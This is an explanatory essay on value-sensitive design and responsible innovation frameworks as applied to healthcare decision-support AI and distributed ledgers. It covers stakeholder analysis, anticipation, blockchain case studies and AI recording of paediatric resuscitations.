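# Value-Sensitive Design and Responsible Innovation for AI and Distributed Ledgers in Healthcare

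## The two frameworks and the two technologies

Value-sensitive design (VSD) is a method for considering human values throughout the design of a technology. Batya Friedman, who studies how people and computers interact, began it in the 1990s. The newer responsible innovation framework is meant for steering whole research projects. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, drew it up for the UK research councils, the public bodies that fund academic research. Both frameworks assume that people who build a technology make moral choices as they go, whether or not they notice, and that those choices are easier to revisit early than late.

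Health services face such choices with two rather different technologies. Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians predictions, alerts or advice about a patient, and much of it now uses models fitted to data from past patients. A distributed ledger is a record of which several parties keep matching copies, using a shared rule for adding entries. Blockchain is the best-known kind.

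### Value-sensitive design

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method to a 1992 paper by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computer systems. Friedman named the method in a 1996 magazine article. In 1999, Friedman and Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up a value sensitive design laboratory. According to the laboratory's page, *About VSD*, designers in East Africa have used its Envisioning Cards, a general-purpose toolkit, to help design national health care systems.

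The meaning of "value" has narrowed in value-sensitive design. The 2006 book chapter *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) counted as a value whatever a person or group considers important in life, with examples ranging from clean air and friendship to morning tea. The current definition, in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017), still covers what matters to people but adds "a focus on ethics and morality". On a hospital ward, for example, a nurse may dislike the colour of an alert and also object that the alert pushes staff to overrule a patient's refusal of treatment. The objection counts as a value under the current definition, but the dislike of the colour probably doesn't.

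The word "focus", though, leaves the line between ethical values and preferences vague. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a 2026 paper on assistive technology for older adults, identifies this as VSD's main limitation. Because the method relies on the people affected to name the values, it has trouble telling a defensible ethical value from a preference. Friedman and colleagues address a related problem in the 2006 chapter, where they hold that facts do not logically entail values. So a survey in which most patients accept some use of their records does not by itself make that use right.

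Value-sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use or operate the system, from indirect stakeholders, who don't use it but are affected by it. A nurse who reads an alert is a direct stakeholder. The patient is an indirect stakeholder, and may never learn that the software exists. A value tension arises when serving one value, or one group's understanding of a value, harms another.

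Value-sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) used all three in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, a study of how to secure heart implants that communicate by radio. These implants include pacemakers, which keep the heart's rhythm steady, and defibrillators, which give a shock when the rhythm turns dangerous.

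Conceptual investigation is the analysis of who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake, what each value means, and how those values might trade off. For the implants, the analysis revealed a tension between security and safety. Strangers should not be able to change the settings, but emergency staff at a hospital the patient has never visited must be able to. Surgeons, for example, need a defibrillator switched off before they operate, or it may shock the patient by mistake. Strong access controls therefore protect the patient from attackers but can endanger the same patient in an emergency. The team can identify this tension without interviewing anyone. Conceptual work also includes defining terms. *A value hierarchy for inclusive design of heart valve implants* (2024) notes that "health" could mean the absence of objective disease or the absence of complaints from the patient,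 so a valve could succeed under one definition and fail under the other.

Empirical investigation is the study of people by any social science method. Denning and colleagues interviewed 13 patients with cardiac implants and showed them mock-ups of eight security systems. One was a barcode tattoo that held the implant's password. Computer security specialists had often suggested this to the researchers because a patient cannot lose a tattoo. The researchers had doubts, partly because prisoners were tattooed in concentration camps, and included the tattoo to find out whether patients shared them. Patients' objections to the systems did include unwanted historical associations, as well as damage to their self-image, and the researchers concluded that some technically workable systems were undesirable to patients. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how common such objections are.

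Technical investigation studies the technology itself. Researchers may examine how an existing design affects people's values. A team that included some of the same researchers had shown in 2008 that someone with cheap, home-made equipment could change the settings of one model of implanted defibrillator, read private information from it, or make it deliver a large shock. They judged the risk to patients at the time to be low because the device's radio had a short range. Designers may also build something new to serve the values they have identified. One group designed a wristband that makes the implant ignore unauthorised commands while the patient wears the band. When the band is off, the implant accepts any clinic's equipment, so emergency staff can still access the implant if an accident destroys the band, whereas a lost password would keep them out.

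Friedman and her colleagues intend the investigations to inform one another, in any order and more than once. In their own early example, a project on web browsers, they drew five conditions for informed consent from the research ethics literature: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then rebuilt part of a browser to meet these conditions and tested it with users. The trials led them to add a sixth condition, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent stop reading and answer by rote. The conceptual analysis had missed this, and clinicians who dismiss alerts all day face much the same problem.

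### Responsible innovation and RRI

Stilgoe and colleagues developed their framework partly from a disputed geoengineering project. They define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future" by sharing responsibility now for the course that research and new technology take. This definition is so short that it fits nearly anything, and the framework's substance is in its four dimensions.

Anticipation means working out an innovation's possible effects, including unintended ones, early enough to act on them. It is closer to asking "what if?" than to forecasting. Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions and commitments, including how they define the problem. Inclusion means bringing outsiders into the project, both members of the public and the obvious interested parties, to learn what matters to them about the innovation. Responsiveness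 is the capacity to change the project's shape or direction based on what the team learns from the other three. If a team consults patients for a year but signs contracts fixing every feature before the year ends, it has included patients but can't change the design in response to what they said.

Responsible research and innovation (RRI) is a wider policy movement that has been strongest in the European Union. Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe (2012), in *Responsible research and innovation*, trace it to earlier debates about research integrity and about the ethical, legal and social implications of fields such as genomics. The term became official language in 2011. REF's *Responsible Innovation*, a case study from Britain's national research assessment, reports that the European Commission announced that year that it would reorganise European research around RRI under Horizon 2020, its next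 funding programme. Many writers use "responsible innovation" and "RRI" interchangeably, but below, "the responsible innovation framework" means the 2013 scheme with its four dimensions, and RRI means the movement.

The best-known definition of RRI comes from von Schomberg (2013), a Commission official writing in a personal capacity. *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* describes a transparent process in which innovators and the rest of society become "mutually responsive to each other" and consider whether the innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. This resembles the British definition, but von Schomberg also specifies what "acceptable" and "desirable" mean. In Europe, an acceptable innovation complies with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and EU safety levels, and a desirable one serves goals in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality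 of life and equality between women and men. Von Schomberg argues that the treaty goals already have democratic agreement, whereas citizens of a modern society will not agree on what a good life is.

Stilgoe and colleagues name no ends in their definition and leave each project to settle them by deliberation. The European version is attractive to a health team because it gives the team something to check a design against. Privacy, for example, is a right in the Charter, whatever the steering committee thinks of it. But the same treaty article lists a highly competitive market economy, scientific advance and social protection as goals. When a hospital wants to sell access to patient data to pay for research, those goals conflict, and the treaty does not rank them. A team in Kenya or Canada would have to take its ends from another source.

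### How the frameworks fit together

In their 2013 paper, Stilgoe and colleagues list VSD as one technique for responsiveness, alongside blunter ones such as moratoriums and stage gates (set points at which a project must meet stated criteria before it may continue). This makes sense because VSD applies to an artefact, while the responsible innovation framework applies to a project and the institutions around it.

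In a hypothetical example, a hospital group commissions software to predict which ward patients will deteriorate overnight. Designers using VSD would find out what nurses and patients want the software to protect, then change it accordingly, perhaps by showing the reasons for an alert or by hiding the score from staff who don't need it. The responsible innovation framework would also require the group to ask questions that changing the interface can't settle: whether its real problem is a shortage of night nurses, who gains if the software sells, and who has the authority to cancel the project.

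The two frameworks partly overlap. Friedman and colleagues count social structures as part of what designers can shape, so a VSD team may well propose a new hospital policy along with new code. But a health project of any size also has to deal with the people who fund and govern it, and VSD gives designers no influence over them. The project must also turn "privacy" into a rule about which staff may open which record, and the responsible innovation framework gives engineers little help with that.

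In *Addressing Value Tensions in the Design of Technologies to Support Older Persons*, Felber, Lipworth and colleagues (2025) recommend using RRI and VSD together for sensors, wearables and care robots. They treat RRI as an umbrella term for many approaches. They also report a disagreement about when to consult society. Jeroen van den Hoven, the Dutch philosopher who did most to bring VSD into European responsible innovation, would do so before the innovation process begins, to establish the relevant values, while von Schomberg wants the debate to continue throughout. Von Schomberg's position seems stronger for software that can behave differently two years after its release.

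### A learned clinical model

*Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, a 2025 review, lists the main current uses of AI in healthcare as medical imaging and diagnosis, personalised medicine, chatbots and virtual assistants, and risk prediction. Prediction is the oldest of these uses and the easiest to explain, and AI has been a mainstay of predictive decision support for decades.

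Developers begin with training data: the records of many past patients, each with a set of measurements (age, pulse, blood results) and a known outcome. They choose a formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, and a computer adjusts the weights until the formula's output matches the known outcomes as closely as it can. In a simple model the score for a new patient is

$$p = \sigma(b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n)$$

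where the $x_i$ are the patient's measurements, the $w_i$ are the weights, $b$ is a constant that the computer also fits, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A neural network stacks many such steps in layers, so that the output of one layer becomes the input of the next. Large language models are very big networks whose output is text, and for them there is usually no single score to inspect.

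The software raises an alert when a patient's score exceeds a threshold that someone has set. In a hypothetical ward population of 1,000 patients, 50 will deteriorate. At a threshold of 0.2, the software flags 40 of those 50 and 190 patients who would have been fine, so about one alert in six is right. At 0.5, it flags 25 of the 50 and 38 of the others, so about two alerts in five are right, but it misses 25 sick patients instead of 10. The data alone cannot determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how much a missed patient matters compared with a nurse's time and attention. The person who decides this is often a developer who has never thought of it as a moral question.

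Bias is harder to find than a badly chosen threshold. In *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) imagine a tax office that trains a network to pick out suspicious returns, and their reasoning applies directly to patients. The designers can leave ethnicity out of the inputs, but postal codes may then stand in for it. If they remove the postal codes too, the training data may still under-represent some group or carry the prejudices of the officials whose past decisions the network imitates. Even if the designers fix these problems, the network may behave as if it followed an unfair rule that no one wrote or can find by reading the weights. Umbrello and van de Poel call such bias emergent and opaque.

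Performance also changes with time. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that systems that keep learning after release may lose values that their designers built in. But most of the trouble can arise without continued learning, because the hospital changes while the model's weights stay fixed: a laboratory adopts a new blood test, a nearby clinic closes and sends over a different mix of patients, or staff begin to treat flagged patients earlier, so that the old link between measurements and outcomes no longer holds. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore want VSD to cover the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring after release and redesign when problems are found. This is a substantial addition to the original method, which focused on the design process.

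### A distributed ledger

A distributed ledger lets organisations that don't fully trust one another keep a common record, and it involves no prediction. In another invented example, a hospital, a family doctor's practice and a care home want a shared log of everyone who opens a particular patient's file.

Each of the three holds a complete copy of the log. New entries go into a block, and the software computes a hash of the block, a short string of fixed length that works as a fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the hash from the data, and changing one character of the data gives a completely different string. Each block also contains the hash of the block before it, so that

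$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, d_k)$$

where $d_k$ is the data in block $k$ and $H$ is the hash function. If someone at the hospital quietly deletes an embarrassing entry from block 5, the hash of block 5 changes and no longer matches the one inside block 6. Anybody with a copy can see the break. To hide it, the culprit would have to recompute every later block and get the other parties to accept the result. In practice, then, the record is append-only: a correction goes in as a new entry and the old one stays.

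The parties also need a consensus rule for deciding which new blocks count. *Older LGBTQ+ and blockchain in healthcare* (Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga, 2025) quotes an example of a patient record in which a block joins the chain once a majority of the participants approve it. Public blockchains such as Bitcoin let anyone take part, so their consensus rules have to work even when some participants are dishonest. Health projects have good reason to prefer a permissioned ledger, which only approved parties may read or write.

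A smart contract is a program stored on the ledger that runs when its conditions are met. For example, it might release a scan to a specialist once the patient's permission is on record. Off-chain storage keeps the data elsewhere, such as in a hospital's database, and puts only a reference or a hash on the ledger. The hash lets a reader check that nobody has altered the scan, while the scan itself stays off the ledger, which many parties copy and none can easily erase.

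These mechanisms protect less than enthusiasts sometimes suggest. A hash can show that an entry has not changed, but not that it was ever true. If a clerk enters the wrong blood group, every party will hold the same error. The controlling parties can also agree to rewrite the history, as Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga acknowledge. With three members and majority rule, two are enough. Writers on blockchain also tend to use "trust" to mean the reliability of data. Friedman and colleagues, in the 2006 chapter, describe trust as a relation between people, in which someone who is open to harm from others believes that they would not do the harm, even though they could. A patient may have reliable data without trusting, in this sense, the people who read it.

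Poulsen and Fosch-Villaronga catalogue the uses of distributed ledgers that researchers have proposed or built in healthcare. The most prominent is managing and sharing patient records. Others are tracking drugs through the supply chain, keeping consent forms and data from clinical trials, handling readings from remote monitors, and checking insurance claims for fraud. They mostly list benefits that follow from each system's design, such as traceability or patient control. They say little about whether patients fared better, and they describe research on adoption as still in its early stages.

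### Why healthcare is a hard case

Much of the early work on VSD concerned browsers and office displays, which people can close or ignore, but patients often cannot avoid the technology used in their care. Denning and colleagues point out that nobody can walk away from an implant, and that designers of its security cannot assume the user will be conscious. Someone who arrives in an emergency department in pain is in much the same position with triage software, and consent means less when the alternative is to go without care.

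No software licence removes clinicians' own duties, and doctors remain accountable for their patients whether they follow an inaccurate score from the software or override an accurate one. Medical records are also unusually sensitive, because nobody can replace a leaked psychiatric history the way a bank replaces a stolen card number.

The people who pay for a system are mostly not the people who live with the result. A hospital, insurer or ministry chooses it, often to save money. Felber and colleagues observe that care technology for older people serves economic as well as personal goals, and that efficiency may conflict with what users would call a benefit. In their interviews, a professional carer resented the hours spent taking temperatures and blood pressures, and wondered whether nursing needed to include this work at all. An older person living at home saw visits for these measurements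 as some of the few human contacts they had left. A purchasing department's figures would include the carer's hours but not the value of that contact.

In 2011 the Dutch senate voted down a national electronic patient record over unresolved privacy problems, after 15 years of work and 300 million euros. Von Schomberg attributes the failure to technology driving the project and privacy coming up very late, when it was difficult to settle who owned the data or who would be responsible for mistakes. Von Schomberg believes that involving the public earlier would have made the project more successful, but a single failure can't establish that. Earlier consultation might equally have ended the project early, which would have saved most of the money.

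## Questioning the purpose before design begins

In the responsible innovation framework, questions like those that came up so late in the Dutch project belong at the start, under anticipation and reflexivity. A team can treat each of these as a task rather than an attitude, with a named person responsible for it and a written result.

The hypothetical hospital group discussed earlier wants software to predict which ward patients will deteriorate overnight. Anticipation would produce a few written accounts of how the wards might change once nurses have the software. Reflexivity would produce a list of the assumptions the team made when it accepted the job. This list might include the belief that nurses miss deteriorating patients because they lack information.

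### Product, process and purpose

Stilgoe and colleagues group the questions for a team into those about an innovation's product, process and purpose. They drew the questions from 17 UK public dialogues on new science and technology, where participants' concerns went well beyond safety.

Product questions are about how the risks and benefits will fall on different people, what other effects may follow, and what is still unknown. For the ward software, the team would ask which patients the model tends to miss, and whether nurses will check on low-scoring patients less often than they do now. For the hypothetical access log that a hospital, a family doctor's practice and a care home want to share, it would ask what the log itself reveals. An entry showing that a psychiatrist opened a file reveals something about the patient to everyone who can read the log, even if they never see the file.

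Process questions concern who sets the standards, who decides what counts as a benefit, who is in control and who will take responsibility when something goes wrong. For a learned model, it matters a good deal who chose the outcome to predict. If the developers use past transfers to intensive care, the model learns which patients doctors chose to transfer, and those choices depended partly on whether beds were free. The ledger's three members would have to decide who can admit a fourth and who pays for the care home's copy.

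Purpose questions are about why the people involved want the technology, whether their reasons are open and in the public interest, who stands to gain, and what the alternatives are. The hospital group would have to compare the software with the night nurses it could hire for the same money. The three organisations would have to explain why a database run by one of them wouldn't meet their needs.

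Sorting questions into product, process and purpose helps a team see what it has skipped, although some questions, such as "who benefits?", concern both product and purpose. Stilgoe and colleagues argue that conventional governance deals mainly with products, especially their risks, and that research ethics deals mainly with process, such as the treatment of volunteers. This leaves no one in particular responsible for purpose.

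### Several futures instead of one

A business case normally describes only one possible future. The hospital group's might include a forecast that the software will cut emergency transfers to intensive care by 15%. That forecast is useful because managers can check it later, but it assumes that nothing else on the ward changes.

To practice anticipation, the team drops this assumption and writes several scenarios in which people respond differently to the software. In one, managers use the software to justify cutting the night shift. In another, nurses get so many false alerts that they silence them. The team doesn't need to consider either scenario likely or estimate its probability. The exercise is worthwhile if it leads the team to take a simple precaution now, such as writing a minimum staffing level into the deployment agreement.

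In a foresight exercise, the team looks for outside developments that could affect the project, such as a new blood test or a change in privacy law, and compiles a watch list. Technology assessment is a fuller study of a technology's wider consequences, often done for a parliament or ministry. It compares options, which may include leaving the technology alone, but it takes time and works best once the technology is fairly well defined.

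There is some evidence that scenarios help people without technical knowledge to contribute. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2024) describes focus groups in which nursing students discussed robots for the care of older people. The students had no experience with robots, but when the researchers showed them concrete scenarios, they raised concerns and suggested set-ups that the research team had not thought of. However, the scenarios came from systems already under development, so the students were better placed to comment on how a robot should work on a ward than on whether the ward should have one.

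Companies seem to skip anticipation more readily than the framework's other dimensions. *Responsible impact and the reinforcement of responsible innovation in the public sector ecosystem* (2023) draws on 25 interviews, conducted between 2017 and 2019, with leaders of 18 digital health firms in the UK and Norway. The researchers found inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness in every firm, but not anticipation. The founders of one British firm had "suffered from rubbish healthcare IT" and worked closely with nurses on a better product, yet the researchers saw no strong sign that the firm had considered wider harms. People fixing a problem they have experienced may feel little need to ask what else the fix will do.

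The true gap may be wider, because the researchers coded generously. One Norwegian firm complained that suppliers of medical record systems won't exchange data with small companies. The researchers counted this as anticipation, although it concerns a commercial obstacle and has little to do with foreseeing effects on patients.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge gave the standard argument against waiting to see what a technology does. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time they know, it has become so entangled with everything around it that change is slow and expensive.

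The dilemma applies to software too. Developers can retrain a model overnight, but if the hospital group has cut its night shift, stopped training nurses in the old observation routine and signed a seven-year contract, retraining the model will not reverse those changes. The dilemma is worse for a ledger. Before launch, the three organisations can change what goes into the log at a single meeting. After launch, they all have to agree and update their systems, and the old entries remain.

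Anticipation does not remove the dilemma, because a team that writes ten scenarios may still miss the one that happens. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out wrong. For the hospital group, this might mean a one-year contract and a ward that keeps its old routine during the trial. The team does not have to foresee every effect if it identifies which choices would be hard to undo and delays them or makes them smaller.

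### An ethicist inside the team

Another response to the dilemma is to have someone in the project watch for problems as they appear. *Embedded ethics*, a 2022 proposal for medical AI, describes regular exchanges between ethicists and developers throughout development, and notes that the approach is related to RRI. Willem and colleagues have since published a toolbox based on seven health AI projects they have run since a 2019 pilot at the Technical University of Munich.

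During the design and proposal stage, the embedded researcher, who is an ethicist or social scientist, learns how the project works, maps the people with a stake in it, reviews the literature and agrees with colleagues on what the role includes. During research and development, the researcher attends team meetings, observes the work, interviews people inside and outside the project, reports back and negotiates changes. At the end, the researcher checks what became of the issues, makes sure the team reports the limitations of its results, and publishes both separately and with the engineers and doctors. The toolbox has nine methods: stakeholder analysis, literature reviews, ethnography, interviews with colleagues, focus groups, interviews with affected groups, bias analysis, workshops and joint publication.

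The interviews with colleagues come closest to reflexivity as Stilgoe et al. describe it. The researcher asks engineers how they came to the topic, why they organise their work as they do, what pressures shape it and what they think it is for. In a robotics project for older people, these interviews showed how the engineers understood healthcare and how that understanding had led them towards some robots and away from others. The researchers then brought engineers and nurses together in workshops. In one, mixed groups built a care robot from LEGO bricks, explained the values in their model, and drew up a shared framework for the rest of the project.

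In a project on brain implants, embedded researchers observed the project's researchers and their patients and found gaps in what happens when a clinical trial ends, including who maintains the implant. They concluded that such trials need exit plans. In a project on chest X-rays, a bias analysis found that the gap in the model's performance between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, so the model did especially badly on old women. Checking sex or age alone would have understated the problem.

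Willem and colleagues also report two problems. Technical colleagues often wanted the embedded researcher to judge their research ethics as an ethics board would, which left less time for studying the technology's effects. Partners worried about trade secrets. The group recommends at least one full-time post for the whole project, but concedes that many projects can't afford this, particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

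All of this is the group's account of its own work, with no comparison projects that lacked an ethicist. It describes changes to variables, documentation, exit plans and user involvement, but no project that gave up its original aim. One of the seven projects built an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals, which raises the obvious question of whether an algorithm should give such advice at all. Willem and colleagues' example from that project concerns which variables to include, such as quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. This work is useful, but an ethicist paid by a project is badly placed to argue that the project should not exist.

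### Does the problem need a ledger?

The question of purpose is unusually definite for a health ledger, because an ordinary database is nearly always a cheaper alternative. In *The Health Care Sector's Experience of Blockchain*, Yeung (2021) compared the promises made for blockchain with what health organisations had done. The study built on a catalogue of 128 health applications as of November 2019, which two other researchers had compiled largely from English-language websites. Yeung added desk research across law, computer science and studies of health IT, and held two focus groups of academics and industry experts. The first, held early on, helped set the study's direction. The second, made up mostly of industry people, criticised the provisional findings.

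Of the 128 applications, 65 were in the United States and 12 in the UK, and fewer than half had a product on the market. The largest group, 50 applications, was meant to give people control over access to their health data. But American organisations were mostly working on business records. When a US hospital takes on a doctor, for example, collecting the doctor's certificates can take six months or more, and each organisation the doctor works with has to do it again every two years. One consortium set up a ledger for its members to share checked certificates. Yeung thinks such uses have better prospects than clinical records because a medical degree is easy to verify, rarely changes and means the same thing to everyone.

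Yeung concluded that early activity with distributed ledgers had largely been technology-led, arguably because organisations wanted to work with the latest technology without having a specific need that a ledger would meet. Yeung also identified six obstacles to wider use: organisational commitment, interoperability, governance among the members, data security, clinical quality and safety, and the possibility that an unalterable record is false. No design fully escapes three further tensions, between performance and security, between transparency and privacy, and between trust in the computation and trust in the other members.

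The study has weaknesses as a census because nobody could verify what companies claimed on their websites, and the catalogue probably missed much of the activity in China and Japan. It is also dated, since it covers only the sector's first few years. The reasoning about purpose remains more useful, especially a test that Yeung takes from the computer scientists Karl Wüst and Arthur Gervais. A conventional database is likely to be the better choice if all those who write to the record trust one another, or if a third party that everyone trusts is always online to verify entries. A permissioned ledger becomes a serious candidate when several known parties must write to the same record, do not trust one another, and have no such third party.

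Suppose the hospital, the family doctor's practice and the care home apply this test to their access log. All three write to it, so a shared record makes sense. If all three trust a regional health authority that could host the log, they can use its database. If they suspect that the authority would hide snooping by its own staff, they have a reason to want copies that no single party can alter. Even then, the authority could keep the log and send the others a hash of it every night, which would expose later tampering without a consensus rule.

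They should also ask what the log is for. If patients are worried about staff reading their files out of curiosity, a log will deter staff only if somebody reads it and acts on it. A ledger also won't help if nurses share a login on a busy night, because it preserves false entries along with true ones. Wüst and Gervais argue that a ledger can't safeguard warehouse records if nobody trusts the people recording the goods, and that a database is enough if everyone trusts them. Yeung adds that a shared ledger exposes each member to the others' careless record-keeping, so it can increase the need for the ordinary trust it was supposed to replace.

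Yeung is also sceptical of the most popular purpose in the literature, giving patients control of their records. Some patients don't want this responsibility, and some, including many children and people with severe mental illness, can't make the decisions. In an emergency, staff may need a record before anyone can ask for permission. Patients shouldn't necessarily make every decision about access just because a ledger can enforce their choices.

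### Health ledgers in use

The research literature has not moved far since Yeung's study. In *A Systematic Literature Review for Blockchain-Based Healthcare Implementations*, Shaikh, Memon and colleagues (2025) describe adoption as still limited to concepts and proofs of concept, often with simulated data. Most of the studies reviewed in *Blockchain applications in electronic health records* covered prototypes or pilots. Few used registries of real data breaches, where one would look for evidence that ledgers make records safer.

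*Blockchain for Digital Health Governance*, a scoping review, found 19 studies of systems that had at least reached a pilot or a usability test. Six concern health records or the exchange of health information, including iWellChain at Taipei Medical University Hospital, HealthPocket from Seoul National University and MediLinker from the University of Texas at Austin. In these systems the ledger mainly handles permissions, credentials, access logs and integrity checks. The evaluations covered matters such as whether the system worked and whether people could use it, so they provide little evidence on whether a database would have done as well.

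Estonia has the clearest case of a ledger in national use. According to e-Estonia's *e-Health Records*, a page on a site that promotes the country's digital services, a blockchain called KSI protects the integrity of medical records and of the logs of who has accessed the system. Patients make 2.7 million queries a month, though that shows demand for the records rather than the ledger. According to an announcement by Guardtime, the company that supplies KSI, the patient records sit in an Oracle database, and the ledger only adds an audit trail so that nobody who gets into the records can change them undetected. *Blockchain-based application at a governmental level*, by Semenzin, Rozas and Hassan, found contrasting views inside and outside Estonia's state institutions of what such a system amounts to, depending on whether people had permissioned or public ledgers in mind.

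Estonian health data may have bigger problems than secret alteration. In *Ensuring the correctness, accuracy and timeliness of health data* (2025), the National Audit Office found that patients' information is often incomplete, inaccurate or hard to understand, and that some providers send treatment summaries late or never. In 2024, 79% of the summaries arrived in an outdated format. Errors in treatment as a direct result are rare, but the gaps can deprive people of disability benefits they are entitled to. A country may reasonably want a ledger to protect against tampering as well, but a team could do everything right with the ledger and still leave these bigger problems unsolved.

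The American record is more mixed. MediLedger, a blockchain network for the drug industry, launched a service in 2019 that helped companies check returned medicines and comply with a federal law on tracing prescription drugs. In June 2023 Chronicled, the company behind the network, announced that MediLedger would focus on contracts and chargebacks, which are payments between drug makers and wholesalers. Chronicled sold the checking service to the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy (NABP), whose members regulate pharmacy, for use in what NABP calls a centralised digital platform. NABP did not say whether the service would keep its ledger. But if drug companies are content to let their regulators' association run the service, they have a trusted third party, which Wüst and Gervais would have advised them to look for.

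European drug companies, by contrast, formed an association to take their consortium's ledger work into production. The trade news site Ledger Insights reported the association's first product in 2023, but a launch is weak evidence that the product is in use three years later. Failures are even harder to count, because companies announce their pilots but seldom announce when those pilots end. Yeung noted in 2021 that, according to industry experts, the ledger projects launched in response to COVID-19 had not become established.

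### When the purpose comes with the contract

All this advice assumes that teams are free to question their purpose, but many aren't. A hospital manager signs with a vendor and then appoints a project group, or a funder's call for proposals specifies AI before any applicant has described a problem. Two of the 18 digital health firms also couldn't settle their direction by reflection alone. One, a British start-up, valued patients' insights but considered influential experts more important because they brought connections and funding. The other's Norwegian founder had stopped talking about social benefit to local investors, many from the oil industry, because they took it as a sign that the company would not make money.

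Research ethics review does not fill the gap, because it mainly protects the people who take part in a study. Under the US federal rule on research with human subjects, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they assess. A board could therefore review consent and data protection carefully and approve a trial of the ward software without anyone asking whether the hospital should hire nurses instead.

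Defenders of the framework can fairly reply that Stilgoe and colleagues wrote it for research funders as well as project teams, and funders can ask about purpose before they release any money. Stilgoe and colleagues also had some access to the people who set the terms of funding. According to REF, Owen attended the expert meeting in March 2011 that preceded the European Commission's turn to RRI. Innovators also respond to what funders reward. In the study of digital health firms, the clearest case of responsible practice was a British university group that tracked its effects on society partly because those effects brought the university prestige and money.

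A team with a fixed purpose can also question the smaller purposes within it. If the ministry has decided that three organisations will share an access log, the team can still ask whether the log has to be a distributed ledger.

The reply works better for research than for purchasing. A hospital that buys finished software from its own budget may never deal with a research council, and the manager who has already decided to buy the software may be the only person who could ask why the hospital wants it.

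## Identifying who is affected

Managers buying ward software usually consult the people who will pay for it and sometimes those who will use it. Value-sensitive design requires the team to identify a wider group through a stakeholder analysis. The inclusion dimension of the responsible innovation framework overlaps with much of this analysis, but also involves asking who may question the project itself.

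### Stakeholder analysis

In their 2017 survey of methods, Friedman and colleagues suggest making a first list of stakeholders by analysis alone and then correcting it by talking to people. For the hypothetical ward software, the list of roles would include night nurses, doctors on call, patients, managers who read the monthly figures on alerts, and former patients whose records trained the model. Institutions and whole societies can also be stakeholders, so the nurses' union might get its own entry.

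The team then separates direct from indirect stakeholders. Direct stakeholders are fairly easy to find because they have accounts on the system, but finding indirect ones takes more imagination. Researchers working on a phone app for bus passengers used stakeholder analysis to identify drivers as a key group. For the ward software, an indirect stakeholder might be a patient on another floor whose doctor leaves to answer an alert.

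Many people hold several roles at once. Friedman and colleagues give the example of a planner who uses a simulation to assess a transport plan for the area where the planner also lives. A ward nurse may also become a patient on the ward. If the team invites this nurse only as a nurse, it will probably hear about false alarms but not about what it is like to be a patient while a computer scores your chances. To address this in one study of phone apps for monitoring teenagers, researchers asked participants to answer first as a parent whose family used the app, and then as a parent whose child had a friend whose parent used it.

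For each group, the team writes down the possible benefits and harms to individuals, society and the environment. By now there are normally too many stakeholders for the team to consult them all. Friedman and colleagues advise prioritizing indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected, particularly where there is a moral issue, and large groups who are somewhat affected. They also want the team to justify its choices, including any decision to leave a group out.

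This advice doesn't tell a team how to compare 30 nurses who find the alerts tiresome with two patients a year whom the model misses. It also lets whoever writes the list judge who is "strongly affected" before any of those people have spoken. An easy remedy is to ask everyone the team interviews who else should be on the list.

Low-ranking staff need particular care. Friedman and colleagues point out that such workers may have little control over a system they use every day, and that they need ways to raise concerns with as little risk as possible. An agency nurse who depends on the ward manager for shifts is unlikely to criticise the manager's new software in front of the manager.

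### Who may question the project

A team could complete this analysis and still consult people only about the design. Stilgoe and colleagues describe inclusion as also covering the assumptions behind the project, such as whether the ward's problem is a lack of information. They suggest techniques including citizens' juries, lay members on expert committees and user-centred design.

They also adopt three tests of dialogue from *Acting in an Uncertain World* (2009), by the French sociologist Michel Callon and two colleagues. Intensity is how early the organisers involve members of the public and how carefully they choose the group. Openness is how diverse the group is and whom it represents. Quality is how serious the discussion is and whether it continues over time.

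Suppose the hospital group presents its software to the patient council at a single evening meeting, a month before launch. This consultation does badly on intensity because the design is already finished. If the council members are all retired professionals, it also does badly on openness. If nobody reports back to them, the discussion has no continuity.

All three tests concern the conversation, so a project could pass them and still fail on responsiveness by ignoring everything it heard.

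### AI recording in paediatric emergencies

In a growing number of hospitals, cameras and microphones record the resuscitation of children for AI systems that document procedures, assess the team's performance or learn from the footage. De Masi, Manzano and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is in the Room?*, argue that engineers, researchers and institutions have shaped these systems largely without the clinicians, parents and children being recorded. In this position paper, they draw together research on human-computer interaction, clinical ethics, surveillance and paediatric emergency medicine, but did not run a new study. Their work with clinicians and families on decision support tools for paediatric emergencies also informs their view of what is practical.

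Parents are in acute distress during a resuscitation and staff are busy keeping the child alive, so discussion of consent often has to wait until the child is stable, when the recording already exists. The hospital may want the recording for documentation, debriefing, training, quality review and algorithm development, and a parent who agrees to one of these uses has not agreed to the others. Research found that some parents value live video as reassurance about their child's care, but it also found risks of anxiety and a sense of lost control.

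About half the physicians in one survey opposed recording clinical encounters, citing fears of litigation. Clinicians may also behave differently on camera, and a model trained on the footage would then learn how they act when watched. De Masi and colleagues cite a hospital study that counted 3.75 hand hygiene events an hour when staff were observed and 1.48 when they were not. The effect may be weaker during resuscitation, since a team with a dying child may have little attention to spare for a camera. But interviews about video review in trauma care suggest that recording affects decisions and makes staff hold back their emotions, so the concern is reasonable.

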